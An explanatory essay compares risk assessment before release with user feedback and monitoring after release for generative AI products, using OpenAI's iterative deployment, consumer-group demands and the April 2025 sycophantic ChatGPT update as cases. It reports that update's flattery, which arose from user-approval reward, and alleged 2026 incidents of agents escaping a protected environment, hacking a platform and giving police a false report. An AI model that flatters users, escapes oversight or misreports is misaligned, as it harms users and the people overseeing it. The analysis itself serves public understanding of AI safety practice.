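# Risk Assessment Before Release and User Feedback After It: Two Safety Practices for Generative AI Products

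## How generative AI products are checked before and after release

Generative AI products, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, produce text, images, sound or video on request. They can do harm in ordinary use, for example when a chatbot gets the dose of a medicine wrong or encourages someone in a delusion. Their developers learn about such dangers by studying the product before release and watching what happens once people use it. Consumer organisations want a detailed risk assessment before release and monitoring for as long as the product is on the market. Developers have argued that they can learn much of what matters only from real use.

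People often confuse user feedback with post-release monitoring. User feedback is what users volunteer, such as a thumbs up or down, a comment or a complaint. In post-release monitoring, the maker, a regulator or outsiders systematically measure the product in use, whether or not anyone complains. Consumer organisations ask for monitoring and object to reliance on feedback, so a company does not meet their demand by saying that it listens to its users.

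### The model and the product

Every generative AI product contains a model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, images or sound to produce more of the same kind. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), filters that block some requests and answers, a user interface, and often a memory of earlier conversations and a web search. Many model makers also sell access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and get text back with few of those layers in between. The model and the product may therefore come from different firms. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes providers, who make a model available, from deployers, who build it into something people use, as the payments company Klarna did when it built a customer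 assistant on OpenAI's models. Providers cannot foresee every use, while deployers are closer to the users but may know little about how the provider made the model.

Most safety tests score a model's single replies to isolated prompts and leave out the interface, the user and the setting, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025). In *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026), Microsoft practitioners Palia, Gully and Brooks argue that a product may inherit a risk from its model, but "it does not automatically inherit the safety conclusion" from the model's tests. A product can be more or less safe than its model. For example, a product with access to email can leak secrets that the model alone never held, while good access controls can make a model's mistake harmless.

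In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) audited one OpenAI model by giving it the same 401 multiple-choice questions through the ChatGPT website and the API. On SafetyBench, a set of safety questions, the model answered 88.5% correctly through the API and 85.9% through ChatGPT. With web search switched on, both scores fell and ChatGPT's became the higher of the two, at 84.4% against 80.6% through the API. These gaps are small and come from one product, but nobody could have worked out the ChatGPT score from the API score, or even predicted which would be higher. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found larger differences in measured safety, of about 5 to 20 percentage points, between question formats.

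A company can also change a product without changing its underlying model. The programmer Lucas Hansen told Fortune (2025) that rewriting a system prompt can quickly alter a chatbot's behaviour without a full update. He was commenting after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok. That same week, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in public posts. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that xAI blamed a system update that had Grok refer to users' posts on X, including extremist ones. Even a careful test of the underlying model would have missed a fault that the company introduced afterwards.

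### The steps of a risk assessment

A risk assessment documents whom a product could harm, how, how badly and how often, and what the developer will do about it. One example is an assistant that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the note for the patient's record. Palia and colleagues use this kind of product to show how fluent text can hide a wrong dose or a missing "not"; the other details of the example are invented.

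The assessors begin with the intended use, which is to draft a note that the doctor then checks. They add other uses they can foresee, such as a tired doctor signing the note without reading it. Then they list the hazards, such as a wrong dose or "no allergy to penicillin" with the "no" missing, and ask who would be harmed. Here it is mostly the patient, who doesn't use the product and so will never rate it. For each hazard, they estimate how severe and how likely the harm would be, and they choose safeguards. The product might show every dose beside the doctor's spoken words and prevent the note from being filed until the doctor has confirmed each dose. Some errors will still get through, and the risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk. Someone has to decide whether it is low enough for a release, low enough only for a release to fewer people, or too high for any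 release.

The EU's AI Act requires a version of this sequence, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which do not automatically include general chatbots. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, developers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate the risks under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. They must remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, control those they cannot remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Before the system goes on the market, they must test it against measures and thresholds set in advance and consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18. They must continue this process throughout the system's life, taking into account what they learn from monitoring.

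Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but sets no numerical threshold. Palia and colleagues want the developer to record who accepted the remaining uncertainty, why it was tolerable, and which changes to the product would reopen the question. Outsiders could then challenge the reasoning, though recording it does not make the judgement right.

### Before release

The main check is the evaluation, a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluations are easy to repeat on every new version, so they are good at catching anything that has got worse. A single run is not quite enough, though. Encarnación and colleagues asked a model each question three times under each condition, and it changed its answer on up to 21% of the questions.

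Passing every test also doesn't rule out failures after release. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests, all representative of real conversations, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large, which statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For 3,000 tests it gives 0.1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the product fails in no more than about one conversation in a thousand. At that rate, a product with a million conversations a day could still fail about 1,000 times a day.

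The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the developer can't tell from these tests. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million tests without a failure. Even this illustration is optimistic, because real test sets are seldom representative, since nobody knows exactly what people will ask before the product is released.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the product fail, for example by disguising a forbidden request or wearing down a refusal over many turns. This is better than representative testing at finding rare and serious failures, and a single failure may be enough to act on. Palia and colleagues point out that if a product has once given usable help with a chemical weapon, the developer doesn't need a failure rate before restricting access. But because the attempts don't represent ordinary use, their success rate doesn't measure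 prevalence, the share of conversations or messages in which a given failure occurs. A red team that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has not shown that 5% of conversations go wrong. If it finds no failures, it has shown only that it didn't find any with the skill and time it had.

Developers also run trials in which specialists such as doctors or lawyers use the product and judge its answers, or ordinary users try it under controlled conditions. Trials with ordinary users can reveal unexpected problems. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios with help from either a language model or another source. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), the researchers reviewed 30 of the cases and found that participants often gave the models incomplete or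 wrong information, and that the models sometimes misled participants. They concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict such problems. The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. Newer models may ask better questions, but users will still leave out information.

Another check is staged access, in which the developer first opens the product to staff or a few outside testers, then to more people if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI has also tried to predict a new model's misbehaviour before release by running past conversations through it.

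### The A/B test

A/B testing falls between the checks made before release and those made after it. The company gives a small share of users the new version, leaves the rest on the old one, and compares the two groups' behavior and ratings. Companies tend to count this as a pre-release check because it usually comes shortly before a full release, but the participants are users who bring real problems to the product and can be harmed by it.

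An A/B test is very good at showing which version people prefer, but the preferred version may not be the safer one, as OpenAI found with a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that flattered its users. In a small trial, rare failures may also appear too seldom for anyone to notice them. If 1% of the users in the illustration get the new version, they hold 10,000 conversations a day, so a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will appear about once a day in the whole trial.

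### After release: feedback and monitoring

User ratings can miss rare failures even after full release. As an illustration, if one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong, the product with a million conversations a day has 100 failures a day. If users rate one conversation in 100, whether it went well or badly, about one of those failures is rated each day, and on more than a third of days none is. That one rating is among some 10,000 others, and it may be favourable, since a person who has just received confident and dangerous advice may well be pleased with it. In the 1% A/B test, the same rates would give about one rated failure in a hundred days.

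People who notice a fault probably rate more often than people who don't, which helps with faults they can see. In March and April 2026, for example, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, its programming assistant, each of which made the product worse for some users but did not affect the API. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. The prompt change had been through weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic credits the users who sent in reports or posted reproducible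 examples.

User feedback can reveal problems that evaluations miss. It did so here because programmers could see that their tool had become forgetful, and many of them knew how to document a fault. Even so, Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing their complaints from normal variation in feedback. Feedback is less useful when the people affected can't give it, as with the patient whose record lists the wrong dose.

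Voluntary reports also can't establish how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it. Drug safety specialists have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using spontaneous reports to put side effects into frequency categories.

Monitoring examines the conversations themselves. A company can have trained reviewers score a random sample, or run a program over all the traffic to flag suspect cases. In the illustration, such a program could in principle flag all 100 daily failures, while user ratings cover only one. But if it also flagged 1% of harmless conversations, that would add about 10,000 false alarms a day, and reviewers would have to read through private conversations to find the real failures.

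The European AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on performance throughout a system's lifetime, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Waiting for complaints would not satisfy that requirement. There is less agreement on how to monitor well. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with officials and outside experts. It sorts monitoring into six kinds, from checking whether the system still works as intended to tracking its large-scale effects on people. Participants complained of a lack of standards, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

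Several public databases also collect reports of incidents in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. Rao and colleagues note that each database uses its own criteria, and a workshop participant observed that the incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Harms that journalists don't hear about may therefore never be included.

Outsiders can also test a released product, as Encarnación and colleagues did with ChatGPT. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) ranks testers by how much they can see. Internal teams can inspect the model and its training data. Outside auditors and regulators get partial access, though regulators sometimes get full access. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users can only enter prompts and examine the outputs. That is enough to prove that a failure exists, and often to embarrass a company into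 fixing it, but they would need the company's logs to find out how many people have encountered it.

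## ChatGPT's public release and the objection of consumer organisations

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, open to anyone who created an account. In the announcement, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the product's strengths and weaknesses.

OpenAI already knew a good deal about ChatGPT's weaknesses and listed them in the same post. ChatGPT sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible, and training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could have answered correctly. It could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It usually guessed what the user meant by an ambiguous question. It would also sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and OpenAI expected its filter to miss some unsafe content and block some harmless content.

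Users could report bad answers and filter mistakes through the interface. OpenAI was most interested in harmful answers that might come up in real use without anyone trying to trick the product, and in reports of new risks. This was sensible because red teaming doesn't represent ordinary use. Adults could also enter a feedback contest for a chance to win up to $500 in OpenAI API credits.

Although ChatGPT was released as a preview, it had 100 million regular users within two months, the fastest start of any app, according to *Safeguarding AI*, a report by Barrett and Hendrix (2023) for New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

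### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its iterative deployment, the policy of releasing products in stages and correcting them based on what it learns from real use. It said lessons from earlier releases, such as the text generator GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller defence of the policy. The company said it worked hard to prevent foreseeable risks, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab," and that testing could not predict every good use or abuse of its products. Because it ran its best models on its own servers, it could monitor them for misuse and build safeguards against the misuse it found. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, and that firsthand experience had helped people join the debate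 more effectively.

OpenAI had some evidence that feedback helped. Answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as incorrect were a main source of data for improving the accuracy of GPT-4, released in March 2023. By the company's own measure, GPT-4 was 40% more likely to produce factual content than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI didn't separate the effect of the flags from that of the other changes between the two models, and users could flag only the errors they noticed.

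The policy still allowed OpenAI to delay a model's release after training. OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before release, and then offered it to paying subscribers first. The company says it releases systems "cautiously and gradually" to a steadily broadening group, which describes GPT-4's release fairly well but ChatGPT's poorly, because OpenAI opened the ChatGPT preview to the public at once.

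In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave the policy a more theoretical basis by contrasting two views of how AI will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do any mental task as well as a person. OpenAI used to expect a sudden jump. If AGI arrives that way, developers can learn little about the dangerous system from today's products, and the best preparation is to treat those products with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. It now expected a long series of gradually more useful systems, and wrote that in that case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety," because developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

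The argument depends on lessons carrying over from one model to the next, but OpenAI called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepted that the risks of some future model might be unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, it might give only trusted users access to the model, or release tools the model had developed but not the model itself.

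Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the new statement subtly tipped OpenAI towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He objected to this burden of proof, since a developer can always release first and learn later if somebody else has to prove the danger. OpenAI's principles of April 2026 take the opposite approach, at least in writing. The Decoder reports that the company promised to err on the side of caution when in doubt and to loosen restrictions only as evidence grows.

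OpenAI's best evidence for iterative deployment came three months later, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model built to work alone for long periods had misbehaved during internal use in ways that the company's tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added monitoring that could interrupt its work. It then restored limited access, and found that improving the model on tests drawn from real incidents made it safer in later use. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. But OpenAI found the faults in limited, closely watched use while the model was not yet on sale, so the episode supports learning from use but does not show that the public has to be part of the trial.

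Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, nevertheless defended the policy at a conference on 18 November 2026. He said that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), citing the New York Times. He described recent break-ins at several companies' systems by OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) as part of a learning process. OpenAI had by then signed a voluntary agreement to assess risks and work with outside evaluators, and that same week it announced that independent safety researchers would test its models.

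### "Ghost in the machine"

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded, independent organisation that represents consumers, published *Ghost in the machine* in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Other consumer and digital rights groups contributed to it.

The council first describes the chain of firms behind these products, from those that collect the training data to those that offer the service to consumers. It argues that lawmakers can regulate generative AI properly only if they know where in this chain each harm arises.

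It then compares general-purpose models with AI built for a single task, such as spotting cancer cells early. It says developers of a general-purpose model will find it "extremely difficult or impossible" to foresee how people will use and abuse the model. OpenAI had written much the same two months earlier, but the council drew the opposite conclusion, that scientists, lawmakers and regulators should scrutinise such models before many people adopt them. The council also complained that companies had released ChatGPT and similar applications without rigorous evaluation or impact assessment, while outside auditors and researchers were getting less and less access.

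OpenAI would dispute part of that, since it says it tests every system rigorously before release. Outsiders couldn't easily settle the matter. Barrett and Hendrix note that OpenAI described several of GPT-4's shortcomings in broad terms in its technical paper but withheld much else, citing competition as well as safety.

Most of the harms in the council's second chapter are ones that people already faced or could soon expect, such as convincing falsehoods, manipulation by chatbots that imitate human feeling, discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud. The council deliberately left out AGI because it worried that talk of an existential threat to humanity would distract lawmakers from problems with products already in use.

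Two of its examples, both from Meta, bear on whether a company can correct a product after release. In November 2022 Meta released a web demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, but quickly took it down because its output contained many errors and biases. A few months later, Meta gave the model LLaMA to researchers who applied for it. Somebody leaked it in March 2023, and anyone with a fairly powerful computer could then run and adapt it. Iterative deployment requires a developer to learn and to correct its product, but the developer of a downloadable model can no longer correct the copies that people have, even if it may still learn.

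After a chapter on existing law, the council turns to what should change. Its demands on risk are:

- Before deployment, the company must carefully assess the risks and take effective measures to mitigate them.
- If it can't mitigate the risks, it must not deploy the system.
- After deployment, it must keep assessing the system continuously.
- It must publish documentation.
- Some uses must have approval in advance.
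- Authorities must have the power to recall a system.

These demands are stricter than OpenAI's policy, but they don't amount to a ban or require zero risk. Mitigating a risk means reducing it, so some risk remains. The council would also require advance approval only for certain uses. Companies could release most products on the basis of their own assessments, as long as authorities could inspect the results and withdraw the products.

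The council insists that responsibility must not shift to consumers, which rules out a system whose safety depends on their reports, but it makes no detailed case against thumbs up and thumbs down ratings. Where it discusses feedback directly, its concern is market power. Large companies have more users and therefore more data, and if they train their models on users' conversations and feedback, they can improve them faster than smaller competitors can improve theirs. The council doesn't test whether ratings are good at detecting harm.

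### The calls for regulators to act

The Norwegian Consumer Council launched the report together with consumer groups from across Europe and the United States. In its launch statement, *New report* (2023), the council asked for stronger protection so that companies would not use consumers as "laboratory animals" for new technologies. Finn Myrstad, its director of digital policy, pointed out that good international rules would take several years, while people were already using the products. He wanted national authorities to enforce existing laws in the meantime.

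BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations, coordinated the European side. Groups from 14 countries asked their authorities for urgent investigations, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023). BEUC's deputy head, Ursula Pachl, told safety, data and consumer protection authorities to begin at once and "not wait idly" until consumers had suffered harm. BEUC had already written to consumer authorities in April. In the United States, members of the Trans-Atlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD) made similar requests in a letter to President Joe Biden, according to TACD's *Generative AI threatens consumer rights*. They asked the government to enforce existing laws and pass new ones where those fell short. The EU has since adopted the AI Act, which sets duties for high-risk systems.

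Barrett and Hendrix published their report in the same month and went further than the Norwegian council. They listed premature release and corporate secrecy as dangers that made all the others worse. They said companies should test AI systems "primarily in the lab, not after they are released," and release them only once "proven safe and effective for their intended use". Monitoring should continue after release, and a company might have to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous.

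This is close to the standard for a new medicine, and it is hard to apply to a chatbot. A general-purpose product has no single intended use for which anyone could prove it safe, and even a long run of tests without a failure only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, as the rule of three shows. In a reasonable version of the recommendation, a regulator could require proof that a named use, such as drafting medical notes, carries a risk below some limit. This resembles the council's demand for approval of some uses.

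### The dispute in 2026

Three years later, the consumer organisations had moved closer to the groups that worry about catastrophe. On 16 September 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders and members of the US Senate. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, two long-established American consumer groups, signed alongside groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026).

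The signers asked that the government, not companies, set binding safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted audits to be mandatory and independent, because companies decide how far voluntary commitments go. They also wanted more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally", citing a summer of incidents in which models had escaped human oversight. They listed further protections for children who use chatbots among the measures that deserve attention. They called all this a minimum, but didn't ask for a public authority to approve every product before release. Unlike the Norwegian council in 2023, they put catastrophic and "plausibly existential" risks first.

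On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked the judge to stop these companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including their computers.

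Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It also cites incidents from the preceding months. The plaintiffs say that in July hundreds of agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. They also say that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database, and that an Anthropic model gave the Philadelphia police a false report. On 13 November, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the allegations and that no defendant had filed a response.

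The Norwegian council would let a company deploy a system once it had assessed and mitigated the risks. The plaintiffs want a freeze on development as well as deployment, because they believe the companies have no realistic plan for preventing harm. If they are right, no assessment before release would be enough, since a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### What follows if nobody can foresee the uses

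OpenAI and the Norwegian council start from the same premise, but it doesn't settle the argument for either of them. Many risks are foreseeable. Before the public had used ChatGPT, OpenAI had already listed false answers and compliance with harmful requests among its faults. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a new model had reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks and would need stronger safeguards for release. Evaluations found that danger in advance. The limits of foresight are no reason for a company to skip assessing the risks it can already see.

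The council's conclusion also needs more support when it is applied to risks that nobody has imagined. No one can check for these before release, but scrutiny at that stage can determine how many people the product reaches at first, how closely the developer monitors it and how quickly the developer can withdraw it.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. If an unforeseen fault occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a developer that checks every conversation needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. A product with a million conversations a day reaches that number in just over seven hours, while a trial with 1% of that traffic takes 30 days. In either case, about three failures will have happened by then. If the developer then needs a week to understand and fix the fault, the full release will produce about 70 more failures in that week, and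 the trial probably one or none.

Wide release therefore helps the developer find faults quickly, but it does more harm the longer the developer takes to react. That trade-off may be acceptable when the fault is an invented book title, but looks much worse when it is dangerous medical advice.

If the developer waits for ratings, and users rate one in every 100 conversations, as assumed earlier, it needs about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance that at least one failure gets a rating. That takes a month of full release, and about 300 failures will have happened by then. OpenAI's argument that it must learn from real use therefore supports monitoring, but it is a rather weak argument for relying on feedback that users volunteer.

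OpenAI's position is much stronger for harms that appear only when millions of people use a product. The council itself feared that cheap AI-written text would displace human work and lower the quality of services such as customer support. No small trial could have measured that, because the effect depends on how many firms adopt the technology. Of the measures the council demanded, only continuous assessment after release could measure it.

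OpenAI can also point to its critics as evidence that exposure helps society adapt. Within seven months of ChatGPT's launch, consumer groups in 14 European countries had called for investigations, and the European data protection authorities had set up a task force. The Norwegian council illustrated its report with a ChatGPT poem and images from several generators. Critics would have found it harder to write about these products, or to interest a regulator in them, if the products had not been released. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which left little time for the adjustment that OpenAI said society needed, and, as Myrstad pointed out, laws take years to make.

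### Who pays for the learning, and what delay costs

People who tried ChatGPT in 2022 got a free and often useful product in return for helping to test it. OpenAI had published its main faults, so a careful user could allow for them. Other people bore some of the risk without this exchange. For example, someone who loses money to a scam written with a chatbot may never have used one. The incidents in the lawsuit resemble a user trial even less, because a hospital or police force that an agent deceives never agreed to take part and has no way to rate the output.

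The developer keeps most of what it learns. Later users get a better product, as they did with GPT-4's greater accuracy, but the developer gains the advantage over competitors. If it also had to pay for the harm, it would have a reason to keep its trials small. Making the developer pay may not work for the largest risks. The plaintiffs cite a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover.

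Delay also has drawbacks, which consumer organisations discuss less. In 2023 OpenAI reported that users found ChatGPT helpful for their productivity, creativity and learning. The Norwegian council accepted that generative AI could make services cheaper, including legal advice. Someone who can't afford a lawyer is worse off if a good product arrives a year late, but it is hard to know whether a product is good before anyone has assessed it. The council was especially sceptical about mental health, where it feared that cheap chatbots would replace effective treatment.

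Holding back a new version can leave people less safe. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a GPT-3.5 model while it was still working on GPT-4's safety. By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, so the public used the less safe model while that work continued. A rule that delayed only new versions would have the same effect and might slow down urgent corrections. The council's demands would partly avoid this because they also apply to the product already on the market.

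Much of the pressure against delaying a release comes from competition. Barrett and Hendrix cite Microsoft's estimate that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google could bring in $2 billion a year in advertising. A company that spends another month testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if users as a whole would hardly notice the wait. OpenAI made a similar point in 2023, when it called for effective governance worldwide so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead". A rule that binds every company removes most of that disadvantage. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. The groups that wrote to the Senate also want common standards, provided the government sets them and can enforce them.

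## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Both sides of the dispute over iterative deployment can cite the case, because user ratings helped cause the fault and get it through review, but public use exposed it within days. OpenAI described its mistakes in unusual detail, first in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then in a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

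The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that it told people they were geniuses and, when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and it acknowledged possible dangers to mental health. The programmer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that it was "like having a digital yes-man available 24/7", and worried that people would make important decisions on advice meant only to make them feel good.

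### How ratings become a training signal

OpenAI takes a base model, trains it on good answers written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No single score captures everything that makes an answer good, so OpenAI combines several reward signals, including whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

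The simplest way to combine the signals is a weighted sum, *R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …, where each *r* is the score on one signal and each *w* is its weight. OpenAI gave neither its formula nor its weights, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a fifth of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher overall, by 0.74 to 0.66. If approval has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. The flattering answer comes out ahead whenever approval has more than a third of the weight.

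OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable to try because, as OpenAI noted, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effects.

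Researchers at Meta have published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out, for their own chatbot, Meta AI. Users can put a heart on an answer, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how the researchers trained a small model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart, counting answers with no reaction as negative examples. They then used the prediction as a third reward signal, alongside helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). They produced three versions of the chatbot by giving the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

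In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by 4%, while the 0.3 weight raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. The answers became more cheerful, and the version with the largest weight developed a strange habit of saying goodbye, in one case repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training had rewarded farewells. A company that judged the A/B test by hearts alone would have released this version. Han and colleagues could see the decline in helpfulness because they measured it separately, and they preferred the smaller weight. They also noticed that their predictor sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing.

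Training can turn a slight preference for agreement into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for agreement with a user's false belief, one kind of sycophancy. In its idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours answers with higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

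If a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers, and these answers earn enough extra reward to double their weight relative to the others, agreement rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 33%. If the developer doubles β, which trains the model harder on the same user preferences, the factor of two becomes four and agreement rises to 50%. The effect nearly disappears where the model almost always gives the same answer whatever the user believes. In computer experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that behaviour drifted as a result in every configuration they tried.

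### The review before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. The one they chose was called HH internally, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

The update did well in the offline evaluations, which covered subjects such as maths, coding, conversation and personality. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health. OpenAI admitted that none of its release evaluations measured sycophancy. Tests for misuse are unlikely to catch flattery, because the people it harms usually have no bad intentions and ask ordinary questions.

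The A/B test also went well. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried HH liked it, and four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those users were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval and then used approval to measure its quality, so the good result was weak evidence that the model was better for people. A larger trial would not have helped. Small trials tend to miss rare failures, but the flattery was common, and the chosen measures probably recorded it as an improvement.

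Daily return was also a doubtful measure because coming back every day doesn't prove that users benefit. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people through a month of daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The finding doesn't show that the chatbot harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more.

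The last check was what OpenAI calls a vibe check, in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some of them said that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If true, their account is more damaging, because OpenAI would have overruled a fairly specific warning rather than failed to interpret a vague one.

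OpenAI released the model because the trial users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call." Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post of the same name, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B results over the testers.

### The rollout and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away. The company spent two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that there was a problem with the model's behavior. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. This was a quick change, but a system prompt affects a model's answers less than further training does. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because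 OpenAI wanted to avoid introducing new faults.

OpenAI corrected the update quickly, and the episode supports its claim that real use reveals things that tests miss. It is weaker support for releasing to everybody at once. The flattery was so blatant that a tenth of ChatGPT's users, some 50 million people a week, would surely have noticed it, and a release limited to them would have spared everyone else.

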